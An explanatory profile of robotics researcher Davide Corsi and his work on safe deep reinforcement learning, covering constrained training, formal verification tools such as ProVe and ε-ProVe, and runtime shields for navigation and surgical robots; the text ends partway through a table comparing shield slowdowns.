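# Davide Corsi: safe reinforcement learning for robots, from Verona to UC Irvine

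## Who is Davide Corsi, and what problem does he work on?

Davide Corsi is an Italian computer scientist who works on the safety of robots controlled by neural networks. He received his doctorate from the University of Verona and has been a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Irvine since early 2024. Most of his papers concern deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The robots in these papers include underwater vehicles, wheeled robots and surgical robots.

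A network trained this way can pass every test its engineers run and still do something dangerous on an input they didn't try. Corsi, Camponogara and Farinelli (2024) found a version of this problem in *Aquatic Navigation*. Their simulated underwater vehicle explored all of a digital copy of a real cave in South Wales without a catastrophic collision, but when they examined its behaviour more closely, they found corner cases in which it was not safe.

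More testing helps less than one might expect. The network in that vehicle takes in 31 numbers at every step, and even if each had only ten possible values, there would be 10³¹ different inputs. Random sampling avoids having to try them all, but it takes many runs to rule out rare failures. Suppose a robot fails on one run in 100,000 (the reliability that engineers call "five nines"). The chance that it completes n runs in a row without failing is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, and n has to reach about 300,000 before that chance drops below 5 per cent. A fast simulator can manage that many runs, but a real robot usually can't, and simulated water never behaves exactly like real water. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) write in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that "empirical safety is not a certificate". They add that even after an enormous number of trials without a failure, failures may appear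 in conditions unlike the ones tested.

Corsi's approach has two parts, which he has described in much the same way since his doctorate. The first is training the network to break fewer rules. The second is formal verification, a mathematical check that covers every input in a stated range.

### From Verona to Irvine

Corsi's first listed publication, from 2016, is about hand gestures for moving around virtual museums. He started working on robots during his master's degree in computer science at Verona, which ran from October 2016 to July 2018. For his thesis, he built a neural network controller for the Franka Emika, a commercial robot arm with seven joints. Six joints are enough to put a hand at any position and angle within reach. The seventh lets the arm reach the same point in many different postures, which gives a controller more freedom but also more room for error. In *Resume*, Corsi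 calls the thesis his first step into deep reinforcement learning and says it already emphasized safety. Alessandro Farinelli supervised both the thesis and Corsi's later doctorate.

From October 2018 to October 2019 he was a research fellow on INTCATCH, a water quality project under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. He worked on the hardware and software of small aquatic drones, and used deep learning to make them navigate on their own. His research has involved water ever since. Water is a hard test for a learned controller because currents push a vehicle off course in ways the controller can't fully predict.

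Corsi did his doctorate at Verona also, from October 2019 to May 2023, with a thesis called *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning: Enhancing the Reliability of Intelligent Systems*. From February 2022 until that summer, he was a visiting researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, hosted by Guy Katz, whose group builds tools for verifying neural networks. Corsi had already published papers on verification in 2020 and 2021. According to his curriculum vitae, the visit taught him more about the subject, which he wanted to combine with his experience in robotics, and introduced him to other ways of working.

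After his doctorate, Corsi stayed briefly in Verona as a postdoc with Farinelli, developing AI for water-monitoring robots to support sustainable tourism. He then moved to UC Irvine to work with Roy Fox, who, according to his faculty profile, founded the university's Intelligent Dynamics Lab. On his home page, Corsi says he has more recently become interested in combining reinforcement learning with foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. In June 2026 he was still publishing from Irvine, with Fox and Kyungmin Kim.

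### Where the work appears

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and Corsi's papers are spread across research communities that don't read each other's work much. Some appeared at general AI conferences: UAI and ICLR in 2021, IJCAI in 2023, and AAAI in 2022, 2024 and 2025. The entry *Davide Corsi* in dblp, an independent computer science bibliography, confirms the last of these. Two 2023 papers appeared at TACAS and FMCAD, which focus on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about software and hardware. Three more appeared at IROS, a large robotics conference, two on surgery (pulling back tissue and steering through the colon) and one on aquatic navigation.

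Nearly all of this is joint work, and Corsi shares first authorship on several papers. He contributed equally with Enrico Marchesini to the 2022 AAAI paper, with Luca Marzari to the IJCAI paper, and with Guy Amir, a member of the Jerusalem collaboration, to the TACAS paper.

The newest venue on the list is the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC), which first met in August 2024 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with 550 researchers attending. UMass Amherst reported that the organisers accepted 115 of nearly 300 papers. RLJ (2024), which publishes the conference's papers, lists two by Corsi and his co-authors, *Aquatic Navigation* and *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

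*Aquatic Navigation* apparently won an Outstanding Paper Award at RLC. The speaker's biography for a seminar at Irvine in May 2025, Corsi (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credits him with the award for work on autonomous underwater navigation. It names neither the paper nor the category, but only *Aquatic Navigation* fits the description. The category matters because RLC gave its awards for specific aspects of a contribution, not for the best papers overall, according to ELLIS Unit Delft's *Outstanding Paper Award on Scientific Understanding in RL* (2024), which announced a prize for a different paper.

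### A robot near a wall

A small wheeled robot can illustrate the ideas in these papers. It has three distance sensors, pointing left, ahead and right, each with a range of 3 metres. It also receives the direction of its target. At every step it can go forward, turn left or turn right. It has no map, so it must navigate using its current sensor readings. Roboticists call this task mapless navigation, and it recurs throughout Corsi's work.

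The *policy* is the trained network that maps the robot's observations to actions. Here the network takes four numbers (three distances and a direction) and scores each of the three actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. Before training, the scores are arbitrary. During training, a simulator gives a *reward* at each step, for example 1 point for reaching the target and −1 for hitting a wall, with a small penalty for every second that passes. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely.

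A policy can earn a high total reward even if it sometimes crashes the robot. For example, a shortcut close along a wall might save time worth 0.05 points per run but make the robot hit the wall on one run in a hundred. With a penalty of 1 point per collision, those crashes lower the average reward by only 0.01 points, so the shortcut comes out 0.04 points ahead, and a policy that maximises reward will take it. The designer can raise the penalty, but then has to guess how high. A very large penalty may teach the robot to keep turning on the spot near walls.

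*Constrained reinforcement learning* takes the collisions out of the reward and counts them separately, as a cost. The algorithm then looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the cost (1 if the robot breaks the rule at that step, 0 otherwise), E is the average over many runs, and d is a limit the designer picks in advance. A limit of one collision per thousand runs rules out the shortcut, however much time it saves. This leaves the decision to the designer, who should be the one to make it. But the method acts only during training, and it assures safety only on average, over the situations the robot happened to meet there. Even a measured cost of zero doesn't show what the robot will do when it gets a combination of readings that never came up in training.

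To go further, one has to write the rule exactly, as a *safety property* that defines which outputs are forbidden for a given set of inputs. For the robot, the property might be that "forward" must not get the highest score when the front sensor reads less than 0.2 metres, whatever the other sensors read and wherever the target is. A person chooses the 0.2-metre threshold, which should depend on how quickly the robot can stop.

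*Formal verification* takes the finished network and the property and looks for a counterexample. In the notation that Corsi, Kim and Fox use, a verifier decides whether the statement

∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

is true. N is the network, and P(x) means that the input x lies in the range of interest, here with a wall closer than 0.2 metres ahead. Q describes the *unwanted* result, here that "forward" wins. In words: is there any input near the wall for which the robot drives into it? Because the question asks for something bad, the good answer is no. A verifier that finds such an input returns *SAT*, short for satisfiable, usually along with the input itself: front 0.13 metres, left 2.41, right 0.02, target straight ahead. If no such input exists it returns *UNSAT*, and that one answer covers infinitely many combinations of readings.

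Many of these networks consist of simple units that either pass their input on or output zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, so a computer can check it exactly over a range of inputs, even though the range contains infinitely many. But a network with 64 such units can have up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, roughly 18 billion billion. Verifiers discard huge batches of patterns at once, but the problem is NP-complete in general, which means no one knows a method that stays fast on every large case. Existing tools therefore work only on fairly small networks. They suit mapless navigation because small networks can do that job, as Corsi and colleagues point out in the aquatic paper. Foundation models are much too large for these tools, and the work in Irvine starts from that problem.

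Verification happens after training and before anyone switches the robot on. It gives the strongest assurance of the methods here, but also the narrowest. UNSAT proves that the network obeys this property on these inputs. If the wall is glass and the front sensor reads 3 metres, the input falls outside the range and the proof doesn't cover it. The property also doesn't cover a robot that turns correctly but hits the wall with its back end. SAT doesn't distinguish a network with a single bad input from one that fails on half of them.

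If the verifier returns SAT and retraining doesn't fix the fault, engineers can still add a *shield*, a separate component that checks each action while the robot runs and replaces it if it is unsafe. For example, if a wall is 0.15 metres away and the policy picks "forward", the shield can substitute "turn left". The shield doesn't need to look inside the network, so it works with networks of any size. It protects the robot at every step it takes, as long as the sensors are right and at least one safe action remains. A robot in a tight corner may have no safe action, because going forward or turning either way would break a rule.

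Corsi and colleagues describe other drawbacks of the shield in the 2026 paper with Kim and Fox. The shield must run its check at every step. When a robot picks from a continuous range of speeds and angles and must follow several rules at once, the search for a safe replacement action can be too slow for a controller that must act many times a second. The replacement may also be poor for the task. For example, the robot might turn left when its target is on the right.

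They also object that, without a check beforehand, nobody can tell how much a robot will depend on its shield. A robot that never touches the wall might have a good policy, or a bad one that the shield corrects every few seconds. They therefore make verification the primary goal and keep the shield as a fallback for inputs where the policy has no guarantee of its own.

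## How did his doctoral work in Verona measure whether a robot is safe?

Corsi's doctoral work measured safety by what he and his co-authors named the *violation rate*. This is the percentage of inputs covered by a safety property for which the network picks the forbidden action. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2023) makes this measure part of a pipeline in which engineers train many policies in simulation, keep the ones that perform best, and verify them. Then they load onto a real robot only the policies that passed.

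Corsi divides a robot's rules into soft and hard constraints. A racing driver should normally keep to the ideal line, but this is a soft constraint because overtaking may require leaving it. Never driving straight into an obstacle is a hard constraint. The pipeline handles soft constraints in training and hard ones in verification.

His reason for the split is that training can't promise zero violations. A learning algorithm changes the network in small steps and usually ends at a policy that is good but not the best possible. Even if the best policy never broke a rule, a nearby one might. For soft constraints this matters less, since an occasional breach can be useful, so Corsi handles them with constrained reinforcement learning. (He writes the rules in a formal language called scenario-based programming.)

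The obvious alternative is to put every rule into the reward:

R = r + α₁j₁ + α₂j₂ + …

Here r is the reward for the task, each j is a penalty for breaking one rule, and each α is the weight of that penalty. Corsi accepts that this works in theory, but argues that in practice the weights become very hard to balance as the number of rules grows. He cites Roy and colleagues, who found that even leading algorithms struggled with more than three requirements, and Yerushalmi and colleagues, whose agents ignored small penalties and did their task badly under large ones. A weight also has no natural scale, so few people could say what α = 7 means for a robot, while a limit such as "at most 5 per cent of steps" is easy to understand.

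Corsi's method keeps the penalty. His algorithm maximises the reward minus λ(C − d), where C is the measured cost and d is the limit. It raises the weight λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, so nobody has to guess the weight.

### ProVe

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced the tool that computes the violation rate, ProVe (short for Property Verifier), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Most earlier verifiers checked whether one output of a network stayed within a fixed range. For a robot that carries out the action with the highest score, a verifier must instead check whether one action's score always stays below another's.

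ProVe starts with a range for each input and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit doubles its first input and subtracts its second, and these inputs lie in [0, 2] and [1, 5]. Its lowest possible value is 2·0 − 5 = −5 and its highest is 2·2 − 1 = 3. If the unit turns negative values into zero, its output lies in [0, 3], and that range goes into the next layer. The final layer gives the lowest and highest possible score for each action.

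If the forbidden action's highest score is below another action's lowest, the network never picks the forbidden action there, so the whole range of inputs is safe. If the forbidden action's lowest score is above every other action's highest, the whole range is unsafe. Often the score ranges overlap, and ProVe can't classify the inputs either way. They may still be safe. If "forward" is the forbidden action, it might score slightly less than "left" on every input, but their score ranges would overlap if both scores rise and fall together.

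ProVe then cuts the input range in half and repeats the calculation on each piece. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds. In one of the paper's examples, a single cut narrows an output range from [6, 56] to [8, 54]. The cutting stops when ProVe has settled every piece or the pieces reach a minimum size, which for a wheeled robot was the precision of its laser sensor. No piece depends on another, so a graphics card can check many at once. In the notation used earlier, the result is

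violation rate = size of {x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))} / size of {x : P(x)}

For the robot near a wall, let x₁ be the distance ahead and x₂ the distance to the left, both in metres and at most 1. A simple policy goes forward when x₁ exceeds x₂ and otherwise turns left. The property forbids "forward" when x₁ is in [0, 0.2] and x₂ is anywhere in [0, 1]. An ordinary verifier returns only SAT, perhaps with a counterexample such as x₁ = 0.15, x₂ = 0.05.

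On a graph, the property covers a strip with an area of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The policy violates the property wherever x₂ is smaller than x₁, a triangle with an area of 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02. The violation rate is therefore 0.02 / 0.2 = 10 per cent.

To find this by cutting, let the score of "forward" be x₁ and the score of "left" be x₂. Over the whole strip, the ranges of the two scores overlap, so we cut it at x₂ = 0.2. (ProVe cuts at midpoints, but this cut keeps the arithmetic short.) In the larger piece, "left" scores at least 0.2 and "forward" at most 0.2, so "forward" never wins, and 80 per cent of the region is certified safe. The remaining square is undecided. If we cut it into quarters, one is safe, one is unsafe, and the two along the diagonal are still undecided. If the undecided part counts as unsafe, the estimate falls from 20 per cent to 15, then to 12.5 after another round, and approaches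 10 from above. ProVe's result is also an over-approximation of the unsafe region, according to *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The violation rate can differ from how often the robot crashes. Corsi and colleagues call it an upper bound on the probability of failure, and support this with 10,000 runs of a simulated pole-balancing task that rarely reached the violating inputs. But whether this bound holds depends on where the robot goes. If the robot in the example works in a narrow passage where both distances stay below 0.2 metres, the share of its possible inputs that are violations rises from a tenth to half.

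### What the tests found

The main test used ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system that is a standard benchmark. Corsi and his co-authors took six networks that all earned the maximum reward and measured their violation rates on two rules: never turn left when another aircraft is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. They estimated collisions by comparing the networks' choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous situations.

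The network with a violation rate of about 50 per cent had an estimated collision rate of 14.21 per cent, compared with 5.04 per cent at a violation rate of 20 per cent and 0.72 per cent at a violation rate of 5 per cent. Networks that looked identical by reward therefore differed almost twentyfold in estimated collisions. A network that satisfied all 15 of the benchmark's usual properties did only slightly better than the best of the six, at 0.56 per cent. These results are good evidence that the violation rate measures something that reward does not, though they come from only six networks, and the "collisions" are wrong choices in a dataset.

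ProVe was also faster than an earlier tool, Neurify. It checked the 15 usual properties in about 19 minutes, while Neurify took seven hours. Most of the gain came from one property that took Neurify more than five hours. On the other 14, ProVe was about seven and a half times as fast overall, though it was slower on four easy ones.

The other tests used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with 11 laser readings, and a Panda robot arm. Early in training, the policies broke few rules because they hardly moved. Safety and success then improved together, but safety dropped late in training as the policies learned shorter, riskier paths. An engineer who kept only the last policy could miss a safer one from earlier in the same run.

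The arm's list of unsafe pieces was short enough that a simple controller could search it before every movement in less than 0.01 seconds. At a violation rate of about 12 per cent, the search would have taken about a second, which is too slow.

### Why exact counting is hard

ProVe's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), by Luca Marzari, Corsi, Ferdinando Cicalese and Farinelli, proves that counting a network's violating inputs exactly is #P-complete, so the difficulty isn't specific to ProVe. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, while problems in NP involve deciding whether one exists.

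The proof uses a known way to turn a logical formula into a neural network. Each true-or-false assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violating inputs would therefore also quickly count the solutions of any such formula, and computer scientists don't expect a method like that to exist.

The paper's exact counter runs an ordinary verifier twice on each region, once to look for an unsafe input and once for a safe one. If it finds both, it cuts the region in half and continues. For small networks with two inputs, this took three to four hours. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

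Marzari and colleagues also offer an approximate counter, CountingProVe. It splits a region so that about half of a sample of violating inputs falls on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the remainder is small enough to count exactly. Then it scales the count back up. One estimate could be badly off, so the algorithm makes 350, lowers each one, and keeps the lowest. The chance that this lower bound is too high is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 per cent. A second run, counting safe inputs, gives an upper bound. For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took four hours and estimated the violation rate at between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent.

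### ε-ProVe: sampling instead of counting

A percentage doesn't show where the unsafe inputs are, which an engineer needs to know to retrain a network on its faults. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), Marzari, Corsi, Marchesini, Farinelli and Cicalese set out to list the safe regions themselves. Listing every safe region exactly is at least as hard as counting, so their algorithm, ε-ProVe, uses random samples.

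The method draws n random inputs from a box, a region defined by a range for each input variable, and runs the network on all of them. It lists the box as safe if every sample is safe and as unsafe if every sample is a violation. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in two and samples each half. It stops cutting at a minimum size ε and leaves any box still undecided off the safe list.

The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If less than a fraction R of a box is safe, the chance that n random samples are all safe is below Rⁿ. So when all n samples are safe, at least a fraction R of the box is safe with confidence

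α = 1 − Rⁿ

For R = 99.5 per cent and α = 99.9 per cent, one box needs about 1,380 samples. For the guarantee to hold for m boxes at once, (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ must be at least α. With 10,000 boxes, that takes only about 3,250 samples per box, and the experiments used 3,500.

On a two-input network, ε-ProVe found 78.5 per cent of the region safe in 0.4 seconds. Exact counting took 234 minutes and gave 79.1 per cent. On a mapless navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took about a minute and certified 64.7 per cent of the region as safe. A million random samples put the safe share at 67.6 per cent, but did not show where the safe inputs were.

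In a region certified this way, up to 0.5 per cent of each box can still be unsafe, and nobody knows which part. That percentage assumes inputs drawn evenly from the box, but a robot might keep returning to the unsafe part and so encounter violations more often than that. The 99.9 per cent confidence also applies to only a single run of the algorithm. If an engineer screened 300 policies this way, the chance that the guarantee fails for at least one of them could be as high as 26 per cent.

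Marzari and colleagues also prove that the algorithm finds at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the true safe area, where d is the number of inputs and k measures how large the safe patches are compared with ε. This guarantee is useful only for networks with few inputs. With k = 10, it is 64 per cent for two inputs but less than 1 per cent for 22, so for the navigation network the measured coverage is much better evidence than the theorem.

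### Surgery

The first surgical study, which came before the thesis, put safety into the reward, an approach the thesis later argued against. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) simulated an operation in which a robot arm pulls fat away from a kidney to expose a tumour. They chose a single penalty because constrained methods would probably hurt performance and a penalty seemed enough for such a well-defined task. The arm lost 1 point whenever its tip left a safe workspace or it touched an organ. They trained one policy with this penalty and one without, using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and checked both against 11 limits on where the tip may go.

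The average violation rate was 3.07 per cent with the penalty and 27.02 per cent without. The penalty barely reduced performance, with an average tumour exposure score of 0.41 with it and 0.42 without. The safer policy had no violations on nine of the 11 limits, but the most worrying result was a violation rate of 24.4 per cent, far above its average, on the limit that protects the spinal column. Pore and colleagues accept that some limits matter more than others and suggest weighting them in future work. In 1,000 simulated runs, the policy rarely reached the inputs that cause violations. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but a disturbed sensor could still produce those inputs.

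The colonoscopy study followed the thesis's pipeline more closely. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), Corsi, Marzari and colleagues steered a simulated camera capsule through colon models made from CT scans. They reduced each camera image to a grid of 16 brightness values, which kept the network small enough to verify. The capsule could turn up, down, left or right, or keep its heading.

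The soft constraint limited contact with the colon wall. The four hard constraints used brightness as a sign that the wall was close. If one edge of the image was very bright and the rest was not, the capsule was not allowed to steer towards that edge. The team trained 5,000 policies, then used an existing verifier called VeriNet to verify the best 300 from standard PPO and the best 300 from the constrained version. The table shows how many policies in each group of 300 broke each rule.

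| Forbidden move | Standard PPO | Constrained PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up towards a bright top edge | 300 | 221 |
| Down towards a bright bottom edge | 246 | 198 |
| Left towards a bright left edge | 80 | 53 |
| Right towards a bright right edge | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that passed all four | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of the colon every time, so no one could have identified the three safe policies from the success rate alone. Constrained training helped with every rule, but only slightly with the last one.

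The result also bears on the pipeline's assumption, stated in Corsi's thesis, that if many policies break no rules in simulation, at least one will probably pass verification. Here the policies sometimes touched the wall, and only 1 per cent of the constrained ones passed, while none trained with standard PPO did. Someone with a longer list of rules might have to train far more policies, or might never find one that passes.

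For the three that passed, the proof covers every image that fits the rules' description, but not every image of a nearby wall. The rules define "bright" as 0.8 or more and "clear" as 0.6 or less, so an image with one square at 0.7 falls outside the proof. That gap could matter because, with one standard policy, changing a single square by 0.18 switched the capsule from a safe action to an unsafe one. Corsi and colleagues planned tests on a real robot and under different lighting.

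### Boats and underwater vehicles

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli built a simulator with moving waves for the INTCATCH boat in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021). The network receives 15 laser distances and the target's position, and sets the power of two propellers ten times a second.

Standard algorithms learned this task poorly, so the team borrowed an idea from genetic algorithms. From time to time, they made five copies of the network, randomly changed about a fifth of the weights in each, and tested the copies and the original on the same targets. If a copy did best, they set each of the network's weights to 60 per cent of its old value plus 40 per cent of the copy's. With this addition, the boat reached its target in over 95 per cent of attempts. Without it, the success rate was at or below 60 per cent for PPO and about 70 per cent for Rainbow,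 another standard algorithm. An earlier genetic method reached 80 to 90 per cent.

Marchesini and colleagues wrote properties for the boat to examine safety separately from success. They checked these properties as ProVe does, by cutting the input ranges into small independent pieces. They also proposed using the unsafe pieces to design a controller that avoids them.

The 2024 benchmark, *Aquatic Navigation*, extended the work to an underwater vehicle. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current state and the chosen action determine the odds of what happens next. Corsi and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail in changing water, where the same reading and action can lead to different results, so lessons from one run may mislead the robot in the next. They trained the vehicle with PPO, using a curriculum that moves from easier to harder tasks and letting the algorithm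 learn some of its own settings. The vehicle used the resulting policy to explore the Welsh cave.

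## What came of his work with Guy Katz and David Harel?

Guy Katz's group in Jerusalem contributed neural network verification, in particular Marabou, a verifier that gives exact SAT or UNSAT answers for small networks. David Harel, of the Weizmann Institute of Science, contributed scenario-based programming, which builds software from separate rules about behaviour. He had worked on it since at least 2001. Corsi contributed robots and reinforcement learning, and the group's navigation study used training code from his public repository.

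Corsi names two papers as results of the 2022 visit. One is about training a policy to follow rules, and the other about checking policies after training. Both use mapless navigation and the TurtleBot3, the small wheeled robot from the Verona experiments. After moving to Irvine, Corsi wrote a third paper, on shields, with Katz but without Harel.

### Rules written as scenarios

The training paper, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022), took two years to find a venue. The same six authors published it in the proceedings of ICONIP 2024, a neural network conference, as *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*. (Anyone looking for the preprint should know that Corsi's thesis swaps its link with that of the colonoscopy study.)

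The paper starts from policies that reached their target about 95 per cent of the time but still behaved oddly. Some turned left and right on the spot. Others made a long series of right turns when a few left turns would have been enough, or turned away from an unobstructed target straight ahead. None of this involves a collision, so penalizing collisions doesn't discourage it.

A scenario-based program consists of small scenarios that run side by side. At each step, every scenario declares which events it requests, which it waits for and which it blocks. The program then triggers an event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. In the paper's example, when a water tank runs low, one scenario requests hot water three times and another requests cold water three times. With only these two scenarios, the six events could happen in any order. A third scenario keeps the temperature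 steady by alternately blocking hot and cold, without any changes to the first two.

Each of the robot's actions becomes an event, and each kind of odd behaviour has its own scenario to block it. The scenario against long turns, for example, counts consecutive left turns. Each turn is 30°, so six make 180° and the seventh breaks the rule.

During training, a block doesn't stop the robot. It carries out the action anyway, and the algorithm records a cost of 1 for that rule. Averaged over all steps, the cost is the share of steps on which the robot breaks the rule. The algorithm then looks for

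max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − Σₖ λₖ(Cₖ(π) − dₖ)

Here π is the policy, J is its expected total reward, Cₖ is its expected cost under rule k, and dₖ is the limit for that rule. (The published paper prints max and min the other way round, apparently by mistake, since its update rules match this version.) Each λₖ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, the weight of the penalty for one rule. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts it:

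λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − dₖ))

where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is one violation per run, η is 0.01, and the robot breaks the rule 13 times per run. The multiplier then rises by 0.12 per round. If violations fall to 0.5 per run, it shrinks by 0.005 per round.

In practice, this basic version was unstable. The multipliers grew quickly early in training, and the robot learned to follow the rules but not to do its job. Corsi and colleagues therefore gave the reward its own weight, α, and scaled all the weights so that they add up to 1 and the penalties together never get more than half. Multipliers of 3, 1 and 2, for example, become 0.25, 0.08 and 0.17, which leaves 0.5 for the reward. They call the result λ-PPO. The drawback is that a multiplier can no longer grow until the robot complies, so the robot may stay above the limit if breaking a rule earns enough reward.

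That didn't happen in the tests, which used more than 100 random starting points per algorithm. With only the rule against turning back and forth, the success rate rose from about 87 per cent under standard PPO to about 95 per cent. With all three rules, λ-PPO still did better than standard PPO, and the three behaviours, which had occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per run, almost disappeared. The rules probably helped because each one discourages wasted movement. Fixed penalties worked less well. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot did its job but kept breaking the rules. Raising the penalty to 1 made it follow the rules, but it then did its job badly.

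The team also ran a verifier on 60 policies from each method, all with success rates above 85 per cent. The time limit was 36 hours for each question.

| Behaviour | Training | Violation found | Proved absent | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning back and forth | Standard PPO | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | λ-PPO | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| Turning more than 180° | Standard PPO | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| | λ-PPO | 0 | 41 | 19 |
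| Turning when the way is clear | Standard PPO | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | λ-PPO | 9 | 34 | 17 |

These results are stronger evidence than the counts from simulation, but they also show the limits of training. More than a third of the λ-PPO policies could still turn back and forth on some input, although they hardly ever did so in the simulator.

Rules about sequences of actions pose another problem. Whether a left turn breaks the 180° rule depends on the previous six actions, but the network receives only the current sensor readings and the target's position, so it can't always distinguish a first left turn from a seventh. Corsi and colleagues leave this to future work. They also warn that the method may struggle with rules the robot rarely breaks, because it gets too little feedback from them. Many of the most important safety rules are rarely broken, and none of the three rules tested was about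 collisions.

### Two survivors out of 780

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues looked at collisions directly, using Marabou to choose between policies that all seemed equally good. They trained the policies with three algorithms: DDQN, which learns how much reward to expect from each action; Reinforce, which adjusts the policy directly; and PPO, which combines the two approaches. From each algorithm they kept 260 policies with a success rate of at least 96 per cent in training.

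Each network had nine inputs (seven laser distances, plus the direction and distance of the target) and two hidden layers of 16 units. Earlier work on the same task had used 64 units per layer. Amir and colleagues cut the number to speed up verification, and the smaller networks performed about as well.

Three of the six properties concerned collisions. They prohibited the robot from moving forward when an obstacle was less than 18.5 centimetres away, either straight ahead or 30° to one side. They applied only when the other sensors all read at least 20 centimetres, so the robot always had room to turn.

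The other three properties concerned loops, in which the robot turns on the spot forever. If the robot turns right, then left, and ends up with exactly the same readings, it will repeat both turns, because the network always gives the same answer to the same input. To check for this, Marabou has to examine two copies of the network in a row. The second copy's input must fit what the robot would see after the first turn, which is hard to work out without a map.

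The team solved this by spacing the laser beams 30° apart, the same angle as one turn. After a right turn, whatever was straight ahead appears on the next beam to the left, at the same distance. Six of the seven readings carry over this way, and one is new. Two copies of the network are enough for the back-and-forth loop, and twelve cover a full circle to the left or right.

Marabou found possible collisions in 752 of the 780 policies, including all 260 from DDQN, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. Only two policies, both from PPO, passed the checks for both collisions and loops. But more policies from PPO than from Reinforce could get stuck turning back and forth (214 compared with 145). About a tenth of the checks, all of them on full circles, hit the 12-hour time limit.

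The team counted a violation only if the forbidden action outscored the others by a large margin, wider than about three quarters of the winning margins they measured in ordinary runs. (For loops, they divided this margin by the number of steps.) They required the margin to compare the algorithms fairly, since each produces scores on a different scale. But the robot drives forward even if "forward" scores only slightly higher than the other actions. So at least 778 policies were faulty, and the two that passed could still drive into an obstacle on an input where the scores are that close.

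These two policies also behaved differently. Amir and colleagues used the verifier to find how close an obstacle could be before each one would no longer move forward. One would advance with an obstacle just over 0.42 metres ahead, while the other needed at least 0.88 metres. The more cautious policy may fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

A gradient attack can look for faults with less computation. It starts from one input and changes it step by step to raise the score of the wrong action. With the same margin, the attack found 1,421 violations of the collision properties, while Marabou found 2,126. The attack also can't prove that a policy has no violations.

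The team then tested the results on a physical TurtleBot, where policies that Marabou had flagged showed the unwanted behaviour. This confirms that the faults also occur outside the simulator, though it is weaker evidence about the two policies that passed.

In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), Bassan, Amir and colleagues, including Corsi and Katz, used verification over several steps to find the smallest sets of inputs that provably determine a robot's sequence of actions.

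### A shield that can switch off

Choosing the best of many policies works only if at least one of them passes verification. For *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and found none that was safe on every input.

One task was Particle World, a simple simulation in which a dot moves up, down, left or right towards a target. The five best policies reached the target about 95 per cent of the time and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier returned SAT for all five. In a separate test without a shield, their collision rates were 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. If those are shares of runs, even the worst policy had more than a 50 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a collision, so the 100 trials were weak evidence of safety.

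A shield brought the collisions down to zero, but it had to check every action, and it changed only about 5 to 11 per cent of them. The rest of the checking was wasted effort. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that unsafe inputs can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is likely to miss. If engineers can find those regions in advance, the shield needs to work only there. The method has five steps:

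1. ε-ProVe, the sampling algorithm from Verona, divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that are unsafe.
2. Marabou checks every region that is probably safe. If it finds a violation, the region moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 per policy in Particle World. The merged regions may take in some safe inputs, but that only makes the shield run more often than it needs to.
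4. A logic solver turns the list into a formula and simplifies it, to make it quicker to check whether an input is on the list.
5. While the robot runs, it checks at each step whether its current input is on the list. If so, the shield checks the action and replaces it if necessary. Otherwise, the policy acts alone.

Most of the work happens before the robot starts. In Particle World, the first step took four to eight minutes per policy and the second took about two hours on a cluster of 160 processors. Corsi and colleagues left the fourth step out of the speed tests because checking the formula was slightly slower than searching the list.

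They measured how many times longer an episode took with each kind of shield than with no shield, using five policies per task.

| | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with a full shield | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Slowdown with a guided shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Share of steps with the guided shield on | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Check on the safe regions | Exact (Marabou) | Statistical (ε-ProVe) |

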